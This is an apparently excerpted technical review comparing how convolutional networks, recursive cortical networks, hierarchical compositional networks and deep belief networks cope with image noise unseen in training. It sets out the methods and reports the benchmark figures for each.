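Here x is the noisy picture and s(x) is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which pictures become more probable. The result is a smoothed guess at the original, and the classifier trains on it under the original label. At ImageNet-C's highest severity, this training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.9% to 20.9%. Also denoising each test picture this way at several noise levels, and averaging the classifier's answers, raised it to 32.2%. Most of the gain came from the test-time step, which raised even a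 ResNet-50 without this training to 27.1%. The 32.2% is therefore weaker evidence that convolutional networks can withstand unseen noise on their own, because a generative model cleans up the pictures before the classifier labels them. The training also adds to the gains from other methods. Combined with AugMix, it gave 29.5% without the test-time step, compared with 26.7% for AugMix alone.

Batch normalisation offers a remedy that needs no retraining. Most modern convolutional networks contain layers that subtract the mean μ of each feature map and divide by its standard deviation. The network stores both values from its training pictures. Noise changes the typical activations, so the stored values no longer fit and every later layer receives inputs on the wrong scale. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*,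 re-estimated them from n unlabelled test pictures with the same corruption:

μ̄ = (N μ_train + n μ_test) / (N + n)

The variance follows the same rule, and N sets how much weight the old values get. With N = 16 and eight test pictures, the old mean counts twice as much as the mean of the test pictures.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C accuracy | After re-estimation |
| --- | --- | --- |
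| Clean pictures only | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| Adversarial noise with local patterns | 50.4% | 58.0% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 59.8% |

Re-estimation with only eight pictures raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 48.6%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar figure, 48.7%, and gives 32 as an example of a sufficient number of pictures. A large part of the ordinary network's failure therefore comes from badly scaled activations, and its filters still carry useful information about the object. But re-estimation changes the problem, because the network gets a sample of the noise before it classifies the pictures. This is realistic for a camera with a dirty lens, but less so for a single odd picture.

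The most recent proposal is to add noise inside the network during training. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues tested this in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), using a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. They measured how a corruption changes the activations of the second convolutional layer and calculated the covariance of those changes, which describes which units vary together and by how much. They then froze the early layers and retrained the later ones on clean pictures, while adding random noise with that covariance to the activations. Accuracy rose from 59% to 82% on Gaussian noise and from 57% to 82% on impulse noise. Training with noise of the same average strength but without that covariance raised accuracy to only 62% and 69%, respectively.

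The later layers never train on corrupted pictures, but the method still needs some in advance to calculate the covariance. When Preble and colleagues calculated the covariance from one type of corruption and tested the network on another, the benefit mostly disappeared. The main exception was Gaussian and impulse noise, where a covariance calculated from either one worked well on the other.

### Gains depend on resemblance

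Excluding a test corruption from training does not guarantee that it is new in any useful sense. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that "solarize", one of the operations in AugMix, puts bright pixels into a picture much as impulse noise does. They set out to measure such resemblances. For any distortion t, they averaged the change it causes in the last hidden layer f̂ of a network trained without special distortions:

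f(t) = E_x [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

The distance between a training scheme and a test corruption c is then the distance to the closest single distortion a that the scheme produces:

d = min_a ‖ f(a) − E_c[f(c)] ‖

Taking the minimum makes sense because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine basic distortions. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally handled a corruption better when their training distortions were closer to it. Glass blur behaved like a noise because it shuffles pixels at random, which would explain why training on Gaussian noise helped with it so much.

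For a harder test, they built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinary network had about the same error as on ImageNet-C.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial noise with local patterns | 48.8% | 53.9% |
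| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Training with patches of Gaussian noise lost nearly all its benefit on the new set, and AugMix kept a little over half. Five other robust models that don't depend mainly on such distortions showed no consistent loss, so the new set isn't simply harder.

Adversarial noise training had sharply different effects on the several kinds of noise in the new set. It cut the error from 68.6% to 35.8% on "blue sample" noise, which scatters dark pixels over the picture, and from 79.0% to 63.7% on single-frequency noise. But the error rose from 71.7% to 75.5% on plasma noise and from 37.5% to 41.0% on brown noise, both of which vary smoothly over large areas. The generator can only make patterns up to three pixels across, so it could not have produced anything like them. Rusak and colleagues' result is best described as robustness to fine-grained noise, including kinds the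 network never trained on.

Work on training distortions continues. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes them as a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

### Larger training sets and current models

Geirhos and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of distorted pictures. They recorded 85,120 answers from 90 observers. The observers practised only on undistorted pictures, which removes one doubt about the 2018 experiments.

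The size of the training set mattered more than any other factor. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures, instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million, came much closer to human accuracy. One of them, Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures and beat people by a wide margin overall. In a regression over all 52 models, large training sets had a highly significant effect on accuracy. Vision transformers, a newer design that compares patches of the picture with one another, had no significant advantage of their own. The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 test sets, including the one with uniform noise. As in 2018, people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds.

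Higher accuracy on noise did not make the networks' mistakes more human. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance, given how accurate each is. On the 12 sets where models beat people, the more accurate models were no more consistent with people than the less accurate ones.

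Pretraining on much more data also makes some of the remedies unnecessary. Schneider and colleagues found that re-estimating batch normalisation statistics lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network, from 66.6% to 56.7% when it had trained on ImageNet alone. When the same network had been pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, its error started at 51.7% and re-estimation lowered it by only 0.1 points.

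Such collections may already contain similar noise, so the artificial distortions of LAION-C are a better test. Li and colleagues found that the best models matched people on three of its six distortions and far outperformed the best human observer on the other three. Those three cover the picture with stickers or shapes or alter its brightness. However, none of the six is pixel noise.

Most recent evaluations concern vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. These models usually process the picture with a transformer, so the evaluations show what large-scale training can do but provide little evidence about convolution. Mild noise now has almost no effect on the performance of some of these models. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the language model GLM-5.3 with an added vision module showed no measurable loss at σ = 0.02, 0.05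 or 0.10, though 0.10 is near the weak end of ImageNet-C's range. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports scores of 59.3%, 60.9% and 58.3% for a multimodal model answering questions about photographs at three rising levels of Gaussian noise. Answering such questions is an easier test than naming an object, because the wording can give away part of the answer.

Noise lowers accuracy more on tasks that need fine detail. *Losing the Plot* (2025) tested how well three commercial models read charts. Under the stronger of two levels of Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 70% to 59% for ChatGPT-4o, from 76% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 88% to 67% for Gemini Pro 2.5. Training can also help a little here. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), adding a denoising task to training raised the open model LLaVA's score on questions about noisy photographs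 from 59.5% to 61.5%.

These models now lose more from resampling a picture or bending its geometry than from noise. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models from four families on 49 distortions, and these two kinds lowered scores the most, by up to 34 points. The study also found that how bad a picture looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Even the mildest glass blur lowered scores by about 8 points on average.

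## How does a recursive cortical network handle unfamiliar noise, and how much better does it do?

For each new image, the recursive cortical network (RCN) searches for the combination of strokes that best accounts for the pixels, and it can treat leftover pixels as noise. Most remedies for convolutional networks change the training images or give the network a sample of the noise in advance, but RCN needs neither. In 2020, George and colleagues reported that noise types absent from training lower a convolutional network's accuracy significantly more than RCN's, but they gave no figures.

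In *Hierarchical compositional feature learning*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Liu and colleagues (2016) tested a simpler model from the same company, Vicarious, on digits with several corruptions it had not trained on. With pixel noise, this hierarchical compositional network (HCN) was 79% accurate, compared with 61% for a convolutional network trained on the same 400 clean digits.

### Contours, pools and surfaces

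RCN describes an object's outline and its surface separately, and it represents the outline with several levels of features. In a three-level example from George and colleagues' 2025 account of the model, the top feature is a whole square, the middle features are its four corners, and the bottom features are short line segments, four to a corner. The features are on/off variables, and larger ones share many of their parts with one another.

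A real corner is rarely in exactly the expected place, so a feature is made of pools instead of fixed parts. A pool is a set of M variants of one part, such as the same line segment at slightly different positions. Exactly one variant is on when the pool is on, and none are on otherwise. Each variant is equally likely, so the choice adds −log M to the log-probability.

Convolutional networks tolerate small shifts in a similar way, through max pooling, but each pool picks its largest value independently of the others. George and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this represents shape poorly, because the parts of a feature can drift apart. RCN prevents this with lateral connections, each of which is a table of which variants in one pool fit which variants in the next. If one segment of a stroke shifts up, its neighbour has to shift with it. The same short line may belong to a sharp corner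 in one shape and a gentle curve in another, which need different tables. RCN therefore keeps a separate copy of the line, with its own lateral connections, for each larger feature that uses it.

The surface model is a grid of patches, each with an appearance such as a colour. Take two neighbouring patches with appearances a and b, and let e be 1 if a contour runs between them and 0 if not. The model adds this term to the log-probability:

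f(a, b, e) = 0 if a = b and e = 0; −c if a ≠ b and e = 1; −∞ otherwise

Appearance can change only across a contour, and each change adds a penalty of c. The outline contains no information about colour or texture, so RCN can combine a known shape with a surface that was not in its training data. People do the same when they recognise a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one.

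The weights in RCN are all positive, so a feature can turn pixels on but not off. Convolutional filters usually have negative weights too, and a bright speck that lands on one of those lowers the filter's output.

### How a pixel counts as evidence

Several features can cover the same pixel. RCN combines them with a noisy-OR: the pixel should be on if at least one of the features covering it is on, but noise may flip it. Let p₁₀ be the probability that noise turns on a pixel that should be off, and p₀₁ the probability that it turns off a pixel that should be on. In the notation that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use for HCN, the evidence that a pixel should be on, as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, is

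- for a lit pixel, log((1 − p₀₁) / p₁₀)
- for a dark pixel, log(p₀₁ / (1 − p₁₀))

If both probabilities are 1%, a lit pixel contributes +4.6 and a dark one −4.6. If both are 20%, the contributions shrink to +1.4 and −1.4. When the model is set for more noise, each pixel therefore counts for less, and more pixels must agree.

George and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that RCN can also estimate these settings separately for each neighbourhood of an image during recognition, and give less weight to a region that looks noisy. Patel and colleagues' derivation showed that an ordinary convolutional network has no separate setting for the noise level.

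### Belief propagation

Recognition means choosing a state for every variable, and there are too many combinations to try them all, so RCN uses an algorithm called belief propagation. It works on a graph with two kinds of node. Variable nodes stand for features, pools and pixels, and factor nodes stand for the rules that connect them, such as the noisy-OR. Neighbouring nodes send each other numbers, called messages. For an on/off variable, a message is the support for "on" minus the support for "off", so a positive message favours "on".

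A variable node sends each neighbouring factor the sum of the messages from its other neighbours. A factor node sends each neighbouring variable the best score it can reach with that variable on minus the best score with it off, given the messages from the factor's other neighbours. This version of the algorithm, called max-product, looks for the single best overall interpretation. Replacing the maximum with a sum gives a version that estimates the probability of each variable separately.

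For a noisy-OR, the message from a pixel's factor to one of the features covering that pixel works out as

m = min( m_pixel + Σ_j max(0, m_j), max(0, m*) − m* )

Here m_pixel is the evidence from the pixel, the m_j are the messages from the rival features that also cover it, and m* is the largest of those messages. Suppose m* is −5, meaning that even the strongest rival is probably off. The second term is then 5, so positive evidence from the pixel passes through up to a limit of 5. If m* is +5 instead, the second term is 0 and the pixel gives the feature no positive support. This effect is called explaining away, because a feature that is already on accounts for the lit pixel, which is then no longer evidence for any other feature.

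The messages travel in a set order.

1. In the forward pass, every factor treats the rivals as off and copies the pixel evidence to all the features that could explain it. Pools pass on their largest incoming message minus log M, and messages also travel a short way along the lateral connections. The result is a list of likely objects.
2. The backward pass starts from the most active objects and sends messages down to their parts. Long-range lateral messages settle which variant in each pool is on.
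3. Further rounds divide the evidence again, now that the factors have information about the rivals.

George and colleagues illustrated the need for this in 2020 with handwriting in which the letters "un" run together. Some of the strokes, viewed on their own, look convincingly like an "m", and the forward pass gives it a high score. But the "m" leaves part of the word unexplained, while "u" and "n" together account for all of it, so later rounds stop counting those strokes as evidence for the "m".

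### Three features and three pixels

The 2025 paper gives an example with three features (a, b and c) and three pixels (f, e and g). Feature a covers f and e, feature b covers all three pixels, and feature c covers e and g. All the pixels are lit, and each feature is more likely to be off than on before any evidence is considered. In the invented numbers used here for illustration, each lit pixel provides evidence of +3, and each feature starts at −2.

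In the forward pass, every pixel adds its full +3 to every feature that covers it. Features a and c each reach −2 + 3 + 3 = 4, and feature b reaches −2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 7. All three features turn on, although b alone would be enough.

If the strongest feature, b, sends its messages first, it sends each pixel's factor b's total minus that factor's contribution, which is 7 − 3 = 4. Since this is positive, the factors cut their messages to a and c to 0, and both features fall back to −2 and switch off. The factors then send b a message of 2 for each pixel, because the best alternative explanation of any pixel would be to switch on a rival feature, which would lower the score by 2. Feature b settles at −2 + 6 = 4, and further rounds change nothing.

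Scoring whole interpretations confirms the answer. An interpretation's score is the evidence from the pixels it covers, minus 2 for every feature that is on. Feature b alone covers all the pixels and scores 7, while a and c together cover the same pixels but score only 5. If b had started at −4, the two interpretations would tie at 5. George and colleagues note that in close cases a slight disturbance to the messages can change the result to a and c on with b off.

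The final messages are still approximate. The exact advantage of having b on is 2 (7 against 5), but belief propagation estimates it as 4. It counts a penalty for a replacement at each of the three pixels, although a and c could replace b for a total penalty of 4. Such errors arise because the graph contains loops. Max-product is guaranteed to find the best interpretation in a graph without loops, but not in RCN, which has many.

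Timing matters as well. If all three features in the example send their messages at the same moment after the forward pass, each one has a positive rival at every pixel. All of them switch off, then all switch on again, and this repeats forever. The usual cure is damping, which mixes each new message with the old one:

m_new = (1 − α) m_old + α m_computed

With α = 0.5, the example settles on b even when all the features update together. Zhou, Dedieu and colleagues (2022), in *PGMax*, tested this kind of damped belief propagation on 20 random networks of 30 on/off units, small enough to find the best answer by trying every combination. Their program found it for 17 of the 20. The test shows that the method often works on graphs with loops, but it doesn't give an error rate for RCN because the networks are tiny and don't have RCN's structure.

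### Specks, gaps and stronger noise

The same example shows why RCN should cope better with some corruptions than with others. The table gives the scores when all three pixels are lit, when pixel f is deleted, and when another object hides pixel f.

| Features that are on | All pixels lit | f deleted | f hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| a and c | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 |
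| a | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A deleted pixel counts against every feature that covers it, so b loses to c. If a visible object hides the pixel, RCN can attribute the missing pixel to that object and give it a value of 0, which counts neither for nor against a feature. Feature b then ties with c. In the 2025 paper, RCN recognised objects and digits better when parts of them were hidden than when the same parts were deleted, as people do.

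A stray speck that none of the features covers doesn't change any of these scores, since every interpretation must treat it as noise. But a speck that falls where a wrong feature has a stroke adds 3 to the wrong interpretation's score. Lines drawn across a digit can do this in many places at once, and they also resemble the smooth contours that the model looks for.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues go further and argue that a model such as HCN doesn't need noisy training images at all, because a different noise level rescales the scores after a single forward pass but leaves the same class on top. This is true when a template of n pixels is matched directly to an image in which h of those pixels are lit, provided that noise turns pixels on and off with equal probability. Each lit pixel then adds L to the score and each dark one subtracts L, which gives a total of L(2h − n). More noise makes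 L smaller by the same factor for every template, so the template with the highest score stays the same.

The argument fails when noise mostly adds pixels. A large template might have 8 of its 10 pixels lit, and a small one all 4 of its 4. If noise is equally likely to turn a pixel on or off, they score 6L and 4L, so the large one scores higher at any noise level. If noise turns on 20% of dark pixels but turns off only 1% of lit ones, each lit pixel adds 1.6 to the score and each dark one subtracts 4.4. The large template then scores 4.0 and the small one 6.4. The argument therefore supports robustness to higher levels of one simple noise, but robustness to a new type of noise needs separate evidence.

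### The 2017 comparisons

Vicarious published its tests of RCN in *Science* in 2017, and George and colleagues summarised them three years later. When RCN and a convolutional network classified images with types of noise absent from their training data, the convolutional network's performance fell significantly more. The summary doesn't name the types of noise or give accuracies, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

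The other comparison tested how well RCN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), both generative models, could reconstruct a digit despite a type of noise they had not been trained on. The 2020 summary doesn't give either model's reconstruction error or state which did better, so it adds little evidence about how the two compare.

The VAE may still struggle because of how its encoder is trained. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) points out that training fits the encoder to one kind of inference, so each different set of missing pixels would require a new encoder, whereas RCN can mark any pixel as uncertain and run the same message passing. However, this argument concerns the encoder and is little evidence of how well the VAE's decoder would score a noisy image under each class.

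### The figures for HCN

HCN has the noisy-OR and the pools of RCN but lacks its lateral connections and surface model. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues trained HCN and a convolutional network on the first 40 examples of each digit in MNIST. For both models, they first passed every image through 16 fixed filters that respond to edges at different angles. The two models had the same number of layers and the same pool sizes. For the convolutional network, they tried several architectures, activation functions and forms of regularisation, and kept the version with the lowest error on clean test digits. They did not retrain either model before testing it on corrupted digits.

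| Test digits | HCN | Convolutional network | HCN's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 88.9% | 90.5% | −1.6 |
| Noise | 79.3% | 60.7% | 18.6 |
| Border | 83.0% | 82.2% | 0.8 |
| Patches | 85.5% | 83.7% | 1.8 |
| Grid | 31.5% | 17.3% | 14.2 |
| Line clutter | 62.8% | 44.2% | 18.6 |
| Deletion | 78.0% | 75.0% | 3.0 |

HCN was slightly less accurate than the convolutional network on clean digits but more accurate on all six corruptions, averaging 70.0% against 60.5%. Pixel noise lowered HCN's accuracy by 9.5 points and the convolutional network's by 29.8. Nearly all of HCN's advantage comes from noise, grids and line clutter. On borders, patches and deletions, the two models were within about 3 points of each other. Even with its advantage on grids, HCN was right less than a third of the time there.

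Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found that a single forward pass was good enough for classification. In that pass, HCN computes the same function as a convolutional network with linear activations and weights of 0 or 1, and they note that copying its weights into such a network would give the same answers. This suggests HCN's advantage came from how it learned its weights and not from feedback during recognition.

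A more direct test of the effect of learning used artificial images that combined a square or a circle with a diagonal line. After training on 100 images, HCN misclassified 0.07% of clean test images. A network with the same functional form, trained discriminatively, misclassified 0.5%, and a standard convolutional network misclassified 2.5%. The process that generated the images matched HCN's assumptions, which gave HCN a large advantage.

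### Were the baselines strong enough?

Vicarious ran all of these comparisons itself, and it also made the noisy digits for the 2017 tests. This is common in machine learning, but it gives a team many choices that can favour its own model, including which corruptions to use and how strong to make them. In the 2016 paper, Vicarious took some care to be fair by fixing HCN's main settings in advance and tuning the convolutional network's settings on the clean test set. This gave the convolutional network an advantage on clean digits, but it may not have helped on noisy ones, because the search would have rejected a network that was slightly worse on clean digits and much better on noisy ones.

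The 2016 test shows that a generative model trained on clean digits can beat a convolutional network trained on the same digits. It doesn't test the generative model against a convolutional network trained on noise different from the test noise. That comparison matters because Rusak and colleagues later found that training with noise helps even against some noises outside the training set.

The convolutional network's 60.7% is also probably a poor guide to what such a network can do with plenty of training data. Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network, trained on all 60,000 clean digits, scored about 95% on impulse noise, though the two tests used different noise, so the figures aren't directly comparable. With only 400 training digits, a different choice of digits could also shift either model's accuracy, and the recursive cortical network paper reports results for one set.

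RCN is accurate with little training data. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Reference implementation of Recursive Cortical Network (RCN)*, a copy of the instructions for the public code, a two-level RCN trained on 1,000 digits gets about 97.7% of MNIST's clean test digits right. Training on 100 digits gives about 90%, though this was measured on only 20 test digits. Mu and Gilmer's network, trained on 60 times as much data as the 1,000-digit RCN, was only about 1.5 points more accurate.

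### Built-in knowledge

RCN needs so few examples because its designers built a lot of structure into it before training. Vicarious calls this structure "scaffolding". It includes the separation of contours from surfaces and of objects from background, the lateral connections, the hierarchy, and a message schedule modelled on the timing of activity in the visual cortex. Each contour feature has two copies so the model can represent which side of the edge belongs to the object.

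These assumptions suit handwriting very well, because a digit is a few smooth strokes on a plain background, and scattered noise is neither smooth nor shaped like a stroke. George and colleagues accept that a model that assumes more can solve fewer kinds of problem. They mention that a convolutional network can learn to classify QR codes and patterns of pure noise, which people find hard to parse or remember. They think this may show that convolutional networks lack human-like biases. It also means that a convolutional network could learn to use textures or other patterns that RCN's contours describe badly.

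The 2016 comparison controls for part of this, since both models received the same edge-filtered images and used the same pool sizes. The remaining difference was that HCN had to build each digit from reusable positive parts. The 2017 comparison tests RCN with all its built-in structure against a convolutional network, so its result can't separate the benefit of modelling images generatively from the benefit of built-in information about contours.

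### Beyond digits and letters

Vicarious's best-known results with RCN are on CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to tell people from programs. One model solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. A model tuned to a single style solved up to 90%. By the usual standard, a CAPTCHA has failed if a program can solve 1% of them. CAPTCHAs contain clutter and overlapping letters, so these results support the claim that RCN can pick out strokes in a crowded image, but they don't measure how unfamiliar noise changes its accuracy.

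Vicarious also tested changes in layout by spreading the letters of its own CAPTCHA images further apart, leaving the letters themselves intact. A convolutional network trained on CAPTCHAs did badly after small changes in spacing, but RCN stayed accurate.

Vicarious also tested RCN on text in photographs and reports that it needed 300 times less training data than a competing model. George and colleagues also show RCN parsing a real-world image. But the noise comparisons used handwritten digits, which have only ten possible labels and almost no surface detail. They don't show how RCN would handle noisy photographs of dogs or chairs, the kind of picture on which Geirhos and colleagues found the convolutional networks' worst failures.

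Long running times and high memory use have been one obstacle to larger tests. HCN took about 17 hours on one processor to learn from 400 digits and needed around 150 gigabytes of memory to store its messages. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues suggest learning from small batches of images to avoid this problem. RCN's public code, which is unoptimised according to its instructions, can take hours to classify the full MNIST test set.

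Zhou and colleagues rewrote RCN's max-product inference in PGMax, a faster package that can run belief propagation on graphics processors. On a random network of 200 units, PGMax took 0.84 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor, while two older Python packages took 378 and 942 seconds. The team included several of RCN's creators, among them George and Lázaro-Gredilla, so this was not an independent reproduction, and the paper has no noise test. In 2025, George and colleagues used RCN to propose how brain circuits might carry out the same message passing, but they didn't run a new noise benchmark either.

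## Why did deep belief networks, which are generative, also fail on unseen noise?

A deep belief network (DBN) learns a model of whole images before it learns to classify them, but this does not make it robust. In 2010, Tang and Eliasmith trained one on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on clean and noisy ones. It misclassified 1.03% of clean digits, 33.78% of digits with a rectangular block over part of the image, 66.14% of digits with a white border and 79.83% of digits with random pixels turned white. Guessing would misclassify about 90%.

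HCN, the simpler relative of RCN, is also generative, but it lost far less accuracy on its own noise tests than the DBN did. Learning a model of images is therefore not enough to handle unseen noise, and the DBN's failure is explained by the details of the model.

### From restricted Boltzmann machines to a deep belief network

The building block of a DBN is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which has two layers of on/off units. The visible units v_i are the pixels, and the hidden units h_j are latent variables. Each pixel has a connection to each hidden unit, but there are no connections within a layer. An energy function gives every combination of pixels and hidden units a number:

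E(v, h) = −Σ_i b_i v_i − Σ_j c_j h_j − Σ_ij v_i W_ij h_j

The probability of a combination is exp(−E(v, h)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all combinations. A positive weight W_ij lowers the energy when pixel i and hidden unit j are both on, which makes that pairing more probable. The biases b_i and c_j set how often each unit is on in general.

Given an image, the hidden units are independent of one another, so a single step gives the probability of each:

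p(h_j = 1 | v) = σ(c_j + Σ_i W_ij v_i), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

Adding up over all settings of the hidden units gives the log-probability of the image itself, apart from the constant log Z:

log p*(v) = Σ_i b_i v_i + Σ_j log(1 + exp(c_j + Σ_i W_ij v_i))

Z has far too many terms to compute, so researchers train RBMs with an approximation called contrastive divergence:

ΔW_ij ∝ ⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_recon

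The first average comes from training images, and the second from images that the RBM reconstructs from its hidden units after a few rounds of random sampling.

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, stacked RBMs by training one on the pixels, freezing its weights, training a second on the first one's hidden activations, and so on. Their network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, with ten label units joined to the top layer. Stacking alone gave an error of 2.49% on MNIST, and further generative training of all the layers together cut this to 1.25%. The best discriminative methods without built-in knowledge of image geometry had errors of 1.4% to 1.5%, so the generative model was slightly better on clean digits.

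### How generative was the network that failed?

Tang and Eliasmith trained their DBN in the same way, but then adjusted the weights purely to improve classification, in 30 final passes through the training set. The finished network labels a digit in one upward pass, like any other feedforward classifier, without calculating how probable the image is. The failure is therefore partly that of a discriminative classifier that was first trained generatively. Tang notes in his master's thesis, *Robust Visual Recognition Using Multilayer Generative Neural Networks* (2010), that most deep networks of the time used their model of images only indirectly, as a source of good starting weights.

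The original DBN classifies in a way that is closer to Bayes' rule. It switches on each label unit in turn and picks the label with the best score under the top RBM. Tang and Eliasmith report no noise tests of this version, but it probably has much the same weakness. It too begins with an upward pass that turns the image into 500 activations. It then compares the labels using those activations instead of the pixels, so noise that corrupts the activations also affects the comparison.

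The upward pass also sets each hidden unit independently of the others, so it has no equivalent of the explaining away in RCN. Hinton and colleagues designed their training method to make this approximation accurate. Ranzato, Susskind and colleagues (2011) point out in *On Deep Generative Models with Applications to Recognition* that occluded pixels seriously violate its assumptions. A similar objection applies to the encoder of a variational autoencoder.

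### Improbable borders and long-range weights

Tang and Eliasmith considered the poor results unsurprising. A DBN models the joint probability of all 784 pixels, and every training digit has a black border. A digit with a white border is therefore very improbable under the model, and the label the model predicts for it is unreliable.

This is only part of an explanation, because an image can be improbable under all ten classes and still be most probable under the right one. An RBM's probabilities are also a poor measure of whether an image looks like a digit. Tang found that a typical RBM trained on MNIST gave a completely black image a log-probability almost 40 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than it gave a typical test digit, making the black image roughly 10¹⁷ times as probable.

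Tang and Eliasmith's other explanation is that each first-layer unit in a standard DBN receives input from the whole image, and its weights far from the pattern it detects are small but not zero. Suppose a hidden unit has a total input of −5, so it is almost certainly off. A two-pixel-wide border turns 208 pixels white. If each has a weight of 0.05, the border adds 10.4 to the input, and the unit is almost certainly on.

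The learning rule does little to prevent this. A pixel that is black in every training image has v_i = 0, so the first average in the rule is always zero. The second average also falls to about zero once the RBM has learned to reconstruct black borders. After that, training hardly changes the weights from those pixels, whatever values the weights have.

The first repair was to connect each first-layer unit to only a randomly placed 7-by-7 patch of pixels. A unit whose patch is in the middle of the image then gets no input from the border. The error on bordered digits fell from 66.14% to 2.46%. The change helped less with blocks, where the error fell from 33.78% to 21.84%, and with random white pixels, where it fell from 79.83% to 65.50%, probably because scattered pixels can land in almost every patch.

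The local network learned from the same black-bordered digits as the standard one, so the errors can't have been mainly because a white border was improbable. Better modelling of digits doesn't explain the local network's robustness either, because with 1,500 hidden units, an RBM with 7-by-7 patches gave test digits an average log-probability about 5 nats lower than a fully connected RBM did.

Convolutional networks also have local connections. According to Tang, their results on random noise and occlusion were very similar to those of the local DBN, though he gives no figures.

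### Finding and refilling corrupted units

The second repair uses a generative model during recognition. Tang and Eliasmith trained another RBM on the first-layer activations that clean digits produce. It has the activations h as its visible layer and 1,000 hidden units z. With weights U and biases d and e, its log-probability has the same form as before:

log p*(h) = Σ_j d_j h_j + Σ_k log(1 + exp(e_k + Σ_j U_jk h_j))

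Noisy images produce activations with a low log p*(h). The procedure raises it by changing the units that appear to be corrupted and keeping the rest. For a noisy image ṽ, the first iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the activations with the usual upward pass, h_j = σ(c_j + Σ_i W_ij ṽ_i).
2. For each unit j, use the other activations to calculate the probability that it should be on:

   p_j = σ( d_j + Σ_k log[ (1 + exp(φ_k + U_jk)) / (1 + exp(φ_k)) ] ), where φ_k = e_k + Σ_{i≠j} U_ik h_i

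3. Replace h_j alone with p_j and measure the gain, Δ_j = log p*(h with p_j in place of h_j) − log p*(h). If Δ_j is greater than a threshold η, release the unit. Otherwise, hold it fixed.
4. Refill the released units with 50 rounds of sampling. Each round draws the z_k with probabilities σ(e_k + Σ_j U_jk h_j), then draws the released h_j with probabilities σ(d_j + Σ_k U_jk z_k). Call the resulting activations g.
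5. Use the DBN's downward weights to turn g into an image v̂, and give each pixel a reliability u_i = 1 − |ṽ_i − v̂_i|.
6. Dim the unreliable pixels, recompute the activations, and blend them with g:

   h_j^new = r_j σ(c_j + Σ_i W_ij u_i ṽ_i) + (1 − r_j) g_j

   Here r_j is the average reliability of the pixels in unit j's patch.

The next iteration starts from h^new at step 2. Tang and Eliasmith lowered η from 2.0 to 0.2 over ten iterations. At first, the procedure releases a unit only if the replacement makes the activations about 7.4 times as probable, but by the end 1.2 times is enough. The cleaned activations then pass up through the rest of the network, which assigns a label.

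Suppose five white specks fall in a patch where v̂_i is 0.1, and the other 44 pixels match v̂ exactly. Each speck has a reliability of 0.1, so it contributes a tenth of its former input. The average r_j is 44.5/49, or 0.91, so the new activation comes 91% from the dimmed image and 9% from g. Dimming cannot add light, because a black pixel contributes nothing at any reliability, so only g can restore part of a stroke that noise has erased.

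The procedure doesn't require a description of the noise. Releasing a unit amounts to treating every possible corruption of that unit as equally likely, whereas RCN has settings for how often noise turns a pixel on or off.

### Errors before and after

Tang and Eliasmith also trained both designs on digits with the test noises added, which gives a useful comparison.

| Network | Clean | White border | Block | Random white pixels |
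| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard DBN | 1.03% | 66.14% | 33.78% | 79.83% |
| Local DBN | 1.19% | 2.46% | 21.84% | 65.50% |
| Local DBN with denoising | 1.24% | 1.29% | 19.09% | 3.83% |
| Standard DBN, trained on the noises | 1.68% | 1.95% | 8.72% | 8.01% |
| Local DBN, trained on the noises | 1.61% | 1.77% | 8.39% | 6.64% |

Denoising cut the error on random white pixels from 65.50% to 3.83%, although all its training data came from clean digits. This is the best evidence in the study that a generative model can help with unseen noise. Both local networks had the same generative training, so the gain came from using a model of clean activations at test time.

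The denoising network did better than the networks trained on borders and random pixels, both on those noises and on clean digits. However, Tang and Eliasmith spread the noises over the usual 60,000 training digits, and a larger network or one trained on more digits might have done better.

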